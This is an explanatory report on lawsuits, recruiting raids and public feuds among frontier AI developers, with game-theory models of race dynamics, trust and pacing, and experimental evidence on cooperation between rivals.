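# Lawsuits, recruiting raids and public feuds among frontier AI developers, and what they show about trust

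## The companies, their shared history and the cooperation that was expected of them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable. Five matter most here: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged with SpaceX in 2026. Since 2023 these companies have sued one another, hired away each other's researchers and attacked each other's honesty in public.

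Many people who worried about the dangers of AI had expected developers to put safety above beating each other, and to help or wait for one another when it mattered. That shared expectation is the cooperative norm. How far the hostility between developers counts against it depends on trust, meaning one developer's estimate of the probability that another will keep its promises. Trust is harder to measure than lawsuits and insults, which don't reliably indicate it. A chief executive can despise a rival and still expect the rival to keep an agreement, or get on well with a rival and expect to be cheated.

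### How the companies descend from one another

OpenAI began as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) named Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that OpenAI could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest because it owed nobody a financial return, and that it would "freely collaborate" with other institutions.

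The announcement does not mention Google, but the founders' private emails do. In 2015 Altman wrote that humanity could almost certainly not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes that message and similar ones. According to Brockman and Sutskever, Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman also wrote that he had heard DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". His account of DeepMind's motive is a rival's hearsay, but it places both distrust and a fight over staff at the very start of OpenAI, in the same months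 that its founders were promising open collaboration.

Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI has given two explanations. At the time, in a notice about its supporters, OpenAI said that Musk's car company, Tesla, was becoming more focused on AI, that his departure would remove a future conflict of interest, and that he would continue to donate and advise. OpenAI (2024) gave a much less friendly account in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, published after Musk had sued. According to this account, the founders had concluded by 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise, and they and Musk had agreed to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, but the others refused. He then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, arguing that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google,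 and left when they refused that as well. The explanations are compatible, since planning to build AGI at Tesla would give Musk a conflict of interest. But the second should be read with caution because OpenAI wrote it while defending itself against his lawsuit.

Anthropic came out of OpenAI too. Dario Amodei had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that came before ChatGPT. He left in 2020 over differences about safety, according to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined them. The two companies also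 had a backer in common. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom OpenAI had listed among its supporters in 2018, led the round, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested.

xAI is the youngest of the line. In a timeline that it published during the litigation, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) dates the start of Musk's competing company to March 2023. So OpenAI's founders set it up partly as a counterweight to DeepMind, former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic after a dispute about safety, and a former OpenAI co-chair set up xAI after a dispute about control. Meta stands outside this descent and comes into the story mainly through its 2025 recruiting campaign.

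This shared history gave the companies reasons for both trust and distrust. People who have worked together know whether the other side keeps its word, and outsiders could reasonably have hoped that former colleagues would find it easy to talk to each other. But they also know why they parted. Rivalry between OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic affected the pace of development well before either company attacked the other in advertisements. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), citing four anonymous sources, reports that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Neither company looks good in this account. If it is accurate, the developers were already racing at a time when there were no lawsuits between them.

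### What the developers and their allies promised

Three documents come closest to founding the norm of cooperation, but they differ a good deal in who made the promise and what it covered.

The earliest call for cooperation considered here is a list of 23 principles that researchers drew up around a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, organised the work. The fourth principle calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among AI researchers and developers. The fifth, on race avoidance, says, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Writing for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) explained that this was thought necessary because the team that develops a technology first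 gets the money, prestige and market power, which gives AI builders every incentive to hurry.

The principle is weak as a commitment. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is an open letter that individuals sign, not companies. It doesn't define a safety standard or include a procedure for complaints. It also requires less than people sometimes remember, since two teams could race as fast as possible and still comply if they kept up their safety testing.

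OpenAI's promise was far more specific. In its 2018 Charter, the company warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

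This is a striking thing for a company to write about its competitors, and the clause did a lot to create the expectation that developers would yield to one another. But it bound OpenAI very loosely, because the Charter gives no outsider a way to enforce it. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close to success, had the right values and was careful enough. A company whose leaders consider a rival dishonest is very unlikely to judge that rival value-aligned and safety-conscious, so the clause could go unused without the company breaking its promise.

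OpenAI later described the clause, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one about assisting other organisations to advance safety "instead of racing with them", which drops the plain statement that OpenAI would stop competing. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) published a new statement of the company's operating principles, *Our principles*, which neither repeated the clause nor withdrew it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

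That reading seems fair, but Altman also wrote in 2026 that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further with its own work. Holding back until a problem is solved is closer to what most people mean by a slowdown than the Charter's 2018 clause, under which OpenAI would help someone else finish. But Altman was making a forecast, whereas the Charter's clause was at least phrased as a commitment.

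The companies did not make a joint promise until 26 July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most capable models (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). The shared announcement, which Google published under the same title, lists three areas of work for the first year: identifying best practices, coordinating safety research (with a public library of tests for frontier models) and building "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies and governments. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to take part in joint projects.

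The founders still had to write the Forum's charter and governance rules when they announced it. Their announcement doesn't oblige members to share any particular finding or set a penalty for withholding information. Neither Meta nor xAI was among the founders. Early doubts were about the companies cooperating too well rather than about their rivalry. Confino (2023), writing for Fortune at the launch, took up the worry that the companies would gain too much influence over the rules that governments were about to write for them.

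The announcement also does not mention slowing down AI development, although the question was being widely discussed. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Forum's founders promised to work together on safety but left each company to decide how fast to develop its models.

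### Three claims inside one expectation

"The labs will cooperate" can mean at least three things, and the hostility since 2023 bears on them very differently.

1. **Developers would avoid open conflict.** They would settle disputes in private, and would not sue each other or call each other liars.
2. **Developers would share safety work while competing.** They would tell each other about dangerous model behaviour, methods of testing and attacks by outsiders, much as rival airlines exchange reports on accidents.
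3. **Developers would slow down together if danger required it.** Each would accept a delay that cost it money and position, on the understanding that the others were accepting one too.

One lawsuit is enough to disprove, for the two parties involved, the claim that companies would avoid open conflict. But none of the documents above promises peace. The Asilomar line about a culture of trust comes closest, and a company can comply fully with the OpenAI Charter while suing a competitor. For anyone worried about AI, peace between companies matters mainly if losing it makes them less likely to share safety work or less able to slow down.

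Lawsuits between AI companies are weak evidence for or against cooperation on safety, because a large company's litigators and safety researchers are different people with different counterparts. What the safety researchers actually exchange is better evidence. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. Only months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had traded insults over advertising. The description of this work is OpenAI's own, and the phrase its policy chief Chris Lehane used, "prioritize safety", does not specify what the three companies shared with one another.

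The claim about developers slowing down together has the most at stake and is the hardest to test, because occasions for it are rare. Hostility matters here mainly through its effect on trust, since a developer that stops while its rival secretly continues loses its position and makes nobody safer. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic has itself fed a race towards ever more powerful models. The race could also have fed the hostility, because companies competing for money and position will find reasons to dislike each other. This second account fits the events of late 2022 somewhat better, since the rush to release ChatGPT came before the public feuds, but one episode cannot settle the question.

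Developers may also fail to slow down for reasons unrelated to how they feel about each other. They may disagree about how dangerous the models are, or their investors may not allow a delay. Antitrust law is another obstacle because it forbids competitors to restrict output by agreement. This became a practical concern after company leaders called for pacing (deliberately slowing the training or release of more capable models so that safety work can keep up) in September 2026. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow AI and basing their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). An outside observer therefore cannot tell whether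 a developer that refuses to join a slowdown distrusts its rivals or is following legal advice.

### The main hostile episodes

The list runs from 2023 to early October 2026. It includes business moves against a rival as well as open quarrels.

- **March 2023:** Musk starts xAI in competition with OpenAI.
- **Late February 2024:** Musk sues OpenAI, alleging breach of contract and of fiduciary duty, as Fortune (2024) reported.
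- **March and December 2024:** OpenAI publishes private emails from Musk in its defence.
- **Summer 2025:** Meta recruits researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with very large pay packages.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude.
- **August 2025:** xAI sues OpenAI and Apple under antitrust law.
- **September 2025:** xAI sues OpenAI over trade secrets.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic mocks OpenAI's advertising plans in Super Bowl commercials. Altman calls them "dishonest", as Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Voices Support For Rival Anthropic's Position On Military AI Safeguards* recounts.
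- **February 2026:** Altman and Amodei avoid holding hands in a group photograph at a summit in India.
- **28 February 2026:** OpenAI signs a deal with the US Department of War after Anthropic refuses the department's terms.
- **2026:** Musk's case against OpenAI and Altman goes to trial, and the court releases the evidence piece by piece, which Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, catalogued.
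- **June 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI disclose filings for stock-market listings a week apart, while executives at each press their bankers for the other's plans.

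## What theory says about hostility, trust and racing

Hostility between AI companies could make a race more dangerous in two ways. A company that dislikes a rival may mind more if the rival wins, even safely, and it may stop expecting the rival to keep its word. Game theorists model the first effect, enmity, as a change in payoffs and the second, distrust, as a change in probabilities. Most of the hostile episodes since 2023 are better evidence of enmity than of distrust, so it matters how much harm enmity can do by itself.

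### Enmity in a race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of an AI race that most later models cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

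The number μ sets how much capability matters. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to differ widely, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

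In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper explains that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
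- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(ne). If μ is at least ne, the teams take full precautions and s = 1. This matches the paper's formula.

The table shows this for μ = 1. Its last three columns give the probability of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas for what the teams know.

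| Teams | Enmity | Safety level, nobody knows any capability | Disaster, nobody knows any capability | Disaster, each team knows its own | Disaster, every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Enmity of 0.5 does no harm between two teams that know nothing about capabilities, but among five such teams it leads to a 60% chance of disaster. Five teams would need enmity of 0.2 or less to be fully safe. So the number of serious competitors matters as much as their feelings about each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of competitors without using enmity. In its model, splitting an industry with fixed resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market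 size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise traces racing to impatience, disaster risk that falls on others and the contest for the prize, so companies can race recklessly even when they are on good terms.

The paper's most surprising result, shown in the columns on information, is that the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own, the strong ones take precautions and the weak ones take risks. If every capability is public, the leader considers only its lead over the second team, Δ. When the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The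 leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than Δ/e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the enmity.

This result concerns information about rivals' capabilities, not their behavior. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, which they recommend building as a way to reduce enmity, and they conclude that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." But their equations model enmity but not trust. The teams can't make agreements, and each correctly predicts the others' choices.

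The private emails of OpenAI's founders about Google and DeepMind are quite good evidence of enmity in this sense, because they concern who builds AGI first and what a rival might do with it. Hiring a rival's researchers or mocking its advertising plans is weaker evidence, since a company that did not care who won might do either for money.

### Trust and the decision to pace

Suppose that two companies can agree to pace, but neither can be sure the other will keep the agreement. If both pace, each gets 4. If one races while the other paces, the racer gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

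Let p be one company's trust in the other, meaning the probability it assigns to the other company pacing. Pacing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both companies prefer joint pacing to any other outcome, but if each thinks the other is 60% likely to pace, both will race. This can happen even when neither is greedy or hostile.

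Enmity still matters here because it changes how much trust a company needs. If a company minds its rival's victory more, so that pacing while the rival races is worth −2 to it instead of 0, it needs trust of 0.8 before it will pace. A company with trust of 0.7 would pace in the first case and race in the second, even though its view of the rival's honesty hasn't changed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, includes a payoff that works very much like enmity. The side that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

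It is disputed whether the AI race is an assurance game. If racing against a company that paces were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round no amount of trust would make pacing worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as a central tenet of the case for racing but disputes it, arguing that racing raises the risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look and that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

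The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for the race to be an assurance game instead. Let q be the probability that building the AI causes a catastrophe, W the gain from winning and D the loss from a catastrophe. Building alone beats a joint pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when q is below W/(W + D) and an assurance game when q is above it. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. For someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A reader objected in the comments that leaders may value winning far more than this suggests, for instance if they hope that AI will save them from ageing and death. That seems right, and it raises the threshold.

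In the post's model, how bad it would be to lose affects how much trust the companies need, but not which game they are in. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a company needs trust of 0.44 when losing is as bad as winning is good, and 0.67 when losing is four times as bad.

Hassabis and Amodei have both described preferences that fit an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange.

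Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, though its core result holds for more players. The number of players makes a large difference to trust. Suppose a company has four rivals, any one of which would spoil the agreement by racing, and it judges each separately. To be two-thirds sure that all four will pace, it needs trust of about 0.9 in each.

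### Repeated play and the chance of catching a cheat

A game with a single choice makes cooperation look harder than it usually is, because real companies can watch each other and respond. Suppose the assurance game lasts ten rounds. A company paces at first and switches to racing as soon as it sees its rival race. The rival either follows the same rule or races throughout. If the company can detect racing after one round, it loses 2 points once by trusting a rival that races throughout, but gains 2 extra points in almost every round by trusting one that follows the same rule. Starting with pacing then beats racing throughout even if the company sees only about a 0.1 probability that its rival follows the same rule.

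Slow detection undoes this by raising the trust the company needs. If the game lasts T rounds and cheating takes k rounds to detect, the company needs trust of 2k/(2T + k). In a ten-round game, a five-round delay raises the figure to 0.4. If cheating stays hidden for all ten rounds, the company again needs 2/3.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Take the version in which racing against a company that paces is worth 5, and suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another. Steady pacing then beats cheating if the rival would notice the cheating within ten rounds and race from then on. If the chance of another round is 80%, the rival has to notice within four. Cooperation is therefore much harder to sustain in a race that may end suddenly because one company makes a leap that nobody else can match.

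In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the 2013 model as static because its teams decide only once. In their own model, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

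The outcome depends on the risk along the path of a race, expressed as a single rate. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting joint pacing can't hold. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can hold, but racing by both firms at all times can't. In between, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. The follower has its own reason to race in this model, and falling behind also drove unsafe choices in a laboratory race, according to the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

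Firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the plan. But if a firm can develop models internally and reveal them only at release, it can cheat and build a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, there can be a maximum delay in responding beyond which pacing fails. They suggest shortening this delay with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-level access to a developer.

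These results also suggest that rivalry doesn't always make things worse. In the 2013 model more enmity never makes the race safer. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a constant risk once capability gets ahead of safety, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff, the level of risk at which pacing becomes possible, from 0.5 to 0.25. Firms with a higher β hurt each other more, so they have less to gain from racing side by side. The damage that rivals do to each other during a race is a reason to call it off, whereas fear of a rival's final victory encourages them to take risks. β is a commercial measure, so it corresponds only roughly to enmity. Still, two companies that take each other's customers aren't necessarily less willing to slow down.

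In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model trust as the probability that a firm's rival is rational, meaning that it prefers to stop if the other firm stops. A firm that isn't rational never stops. They find that when trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is medium, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

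In the paper's numerical example, if news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the boundaries are at trust levels of roughly 0.09 and 0.17. Both are far below the 2/3 in the assurance game above, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever there. How much trust companies need therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think the race is.

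Faster news doesn't always help, either. When trust is about 0.08, speeding up news at first gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has seen the other stop, which destroys the agreement to stop together. Stopping first and counting on the other firm to follow becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still.

### When a feud should lower trust

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a developer's behavior should change the probability that it keeps its promises. That amount depends on how much more likely promise-breakers are to behave that way than promise-keepers. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

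Start with trust of 0.7. Suppose that promise-keepers in this industry get into public feuds with probability 0.8, and promise-breakers with probability 0.9. After a feud, trust should be

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.56/0.83, or about 0.67.

Now suppose instead that the rival has broken a safety pledge, which promise-keepers do with probability 0.1 and promise-breakers with probability 0.5. Trust should be

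0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32.

In the one-round assurance game, the feud leaves trust just high enough for pacing. The broken pledge takes it far below.

On the same figures, the absence of a feud is stronger evidence about whether a company keeps its promises than a feud is, because almost every company feuds. Promise-keepers stay out of feuds with probability 0.2 and promise-breakers with probability 0.1, so the absence of a feud would raise trust from 0.7 to about 0.82.

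These results depend on how often honest companies feud. If they feuded with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the same feud would cut trust to 0.44. The higher figure seems more plausible for AI, since these companies compete for the same staff, customers and investors, and some of their leaders parted on bad terms. But that is a judgement about the industry, and someone who thinks honest companies rarely fight in public should take the hostility more seriously.

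Repeated insults can also mislead an observer who counts them separately. Treating five feuds as independent evidence would lower trust to 0.56, but if all five grew out of the same quarrel between the same two people, most of that drop comes from counting one fact five times. But a feud may also bring out better evidence. If a lawsuit forces a company to release a document about a broken promise, the document, rather than the lawsuit, is the reason to lower trust.

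### Cheap promises and costly signals

A promise to pace is cheap talk, meaning that making it doesn't change the company's payoffs. In the assurance game, a company that means to race still wants its rival to pace, because its payoff is 3 if the rival paces and 2 if the rival races. It will promise to pace as readily as an honest company would, so its rival learns very little from the promise. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei in January 2026 usefully show that both men were willing to state a preference for a joint pause, but a company with no intention of pausing could have said the same.

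Insults are mostly cheap talk too. Calling a rival dishonest carries little risk and may win over customers or recruits, whether or not the speaker believes it and whether or not the speaker's own company keeps its promises.

A costly signal is an act that an insincere company would lose by copying. Under the same payoffs, a sincere company that convinces its rival to pace gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2, while a company that intends to race gains only 1. Suppose that a company can convince its rival by doing something that lowers its own payoff by 1.5, such as delaying a profitable release. The sincere company ends up with 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get from a race. The insincere company would end up with 1.5, which is less. The rival can therefore treat the act as evidence of sincerity, which it can't do with the promise.

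Some acts are good signals because they burden an insincere company more than a sincere one. Letting outside evaluators watch internal development, for example, is a minor nuisance to a company that is pacing but a serious problem for one that is secretly racing. This test helps judge the pacing pledges of September 2026, some of which involved action as well as words.

A lawsuit signals that the company bringing it cares enough about the dispute to spend money and open its own files. The expense doesn't make it a signal of untrustworthiness, because a company that keeps its promises and one that breaks them may both find it worth paying lawyers to protect a trade secret or slow a competitor down.

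### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, analyzes trust and payoffs together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They define cooperation as companies maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety and related work while competing as hard as they like on everything else. A company should cooperate if doing so is worth more on average than defecting, given the probability that the other company will cooperate. The 2/3 threshold above comes from this comparison, which also leads to five conditions that make cooperation more likely.

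The table applies each condition to the assurance game. The changes are one point each and are illustrative.

| Condition | Meaning | Change in the game | Trust a company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is confident that the other will cooperate | p itself rises | 0.67, as before |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | Both pace: 4 becomes 5 | 0.5 |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | Pacing alone: 0 becomes 1 | 0.5 |
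| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting the other | Racing alone: 3 becomes 2 | 0.5 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both defect | Both race: 2 becomes 1 | 0.5 |

With these payoffs, a one-point improvement in any of the other four conditions does as much for cooperation as raising trust from 0.5 to 0.67. This is encouraging because payoffs may be easier to change than opinions. Askell and colleagues point out that regulation and legal liability can make neglecting safety less profitable, and this works even when the companies' leaders can't stand each other.

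Enmity counts as exposure in this account, since it makes losing the race to the other company worse. It has much less effect on the shared downside, because a disaster that ruins the whole industry is bad for both companies however they feel about each other, provided both believe the risk is real. The paper warns about cases where they disagree about the risk. A company that thinks the risk is small sees little harm in racing. More cautious companies expect it to race, which weakens their own reasons for holding back. Disagreement about danger can therefore cause much of the damage that people attribute to hostility.

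Trust and payoffs also affect each other over time. If one company visibly comes to trust another less, the other has reason to trust it less in return, and the two can end up in a race that neither wanted at first. This is the most plausible way for a feud to do serious harm, even when it reveals almost nothing about who keeps promises. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is useful because without it, one misreading of a rival's conduct can set off this cycle. Misreadings are likely because a pledge to develop AI responsibly seldom makes clear what would count as breaking it. A company may also fall short unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences of spending little on safety.

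## Experiments and other industries in which rivals fought and cooperated

Evidence can partly answer whether competitors with good reason to distrust each other can still cooperate. Experimenters have paid thousands of people to play games much like the ones above, and a few researchers have studied how competing companies in other industries treat each other. Hardly any of this work measured hostility. Laboratory players are usually anonymous strangers with nothing against each other, and the industry studies recorded competition, friendship and inspection but not dislike. The evidence is therefore fairly good on what sustains cooperation when people can gain by cheating, but there is little evidence on how grudges affect it.

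### Trust matters most when cheating pays

*Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) pooled 212 results from experiments run between 1960 and 2011 in 28 countries. In each experiment, players could cooperate or do better for themselves at other people's expense. For 147 of the results, researchers had asked players what they expected their partners to do, which is very close to trust as defined here. For the other 65, players had answered questionnaires about people in general, with statements such as "Most people are basically honest".

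Players' expectations of their actual partners predicted cooperation far better than their general trust in people did. Specific expectations had a correlation of 0.58 with cooperation and can account for about a third of the variation in it, while general trust had a correlation of 0.26 and can account for about 7%. So a chief executive's low opinion of competitors in general is a poor guide to whether the company will cooperate. It would be much more useful to know what the chief executive expects a particular rival to do under a particular agreement, and public insults are seldom that specific.

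Trust also mattered more when players had more to gain from cheating. Balliet and Van Lange measured this with an index calculated from the payoffs. They took the payoff when both players cooperate minus the payoff when both defect, and divided it by the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner minus the payoff for being exploited. The index ranges from near 0, when the players' interests conflict sharply, to near 1, when they hardly conflict. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.45 in experiments with an index of 0.5, and 0.65 in those with an index of 0.33, where the conflict was sharper.

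The Prisoner's Dilemma version of the pacing game, in which racing against a company that paces is worth 5, has an index of (4 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. If AI developers face payoffs like these, a loss of trust should reduce cooperation more among them than among companies with little to gain from cheating.

However, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.43 when the players were groups instead of individuals, though only 20 of the results involved groups. Earlier research had also found that groups cooperate less with each other than individuals do. One proposed explanation is that people in groups think more about winning, so their expectations of the other side matter less. Because companies are groups too, two chief executives who trust each other might still find that their companies won't cooperate, and replacing two who distrust each other might change less than people hope.

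All of these figures are correlations, and a player who has decided to cheat may predict that the partner will cheat too as an excuse. If such excuses explained the result, the correlation should be stronger when researchers asked about expectations after the choice, but it was about the same, at 0.55 after and 0.58 before. However, generous people may both cooperate and expect others to cooperate without the expectation having much effect on their choice, so the 0.58 doesn't measure how much more people would cooperate if they trusted each other more. Pletzer et al. (2018) set out to test how far people's social motives shape their expectations.

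### Practice, patience and forgiveness

Most of those experiments ended after one choice, but theory predicts more cooperation when people play repeatedly. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reanalyzed the raw data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, changing partners after each game. In most games, they knew the chance that play would continue after each round.

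The table shows how often their statistical model predicts that players will cooperate in the opening round, for one set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% adds only about 13 percentage points to beginners' cooperation in their first game, but 61 by the fifteenth. People seem to learn from experience that cooperation pays when the game is likely to last. AI developers will not get fifteen attempts at a slowdown with a new partner each time, so the first-game result is probably the better guide to their behavior. However, their staff understand game theory better than the average volunteer, which may make up for some of the missing practice.

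Players also didn't always cooperate when theory allowed it. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the opening round when the payoffs and the chance of continuing made steady cooperation a possible equilibrium, compared with 14% when they didn't. Cooperation also depended on how risky it was. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated how sure a player would need to be that the partner would cooperate until someone defected, rather than always defect, for cooperation to be the better choice. This is the same kind of trust threshold as in the pacing game. With the payoffs used above (5, 4, 2 and 0), a company needs trust of about 0.67 if there is a 50% chance of another round, 0.5 if the chance is 60% and 0.11 if it is 90%.

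At the start of the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated when the threshold was 0.5 or lower, compared with 16% when it was higher. Results varied widely even below 0.5, and cooperation became very common only when players needed very little trust. This supports Askell and colleagues' advice to work on payoffs as well as trust. An agreement that needs trust of 0.67 is fragile even between companies that think fairly well of each other.

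Players also cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating alone. When the loss from being exploited grew by as much as the players would gain by moving from joint defection to joint cooperation, cooperation in the first round of the seventh game fell by about 8 percentage points. This gives some support to the claim that enmity, which makes being exploited worse, harms cooperation by itself.

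Players whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new one. If companies behave the same way, a developer that breaks a promise to one rival may make that rival less willing to cooperate with other developers.

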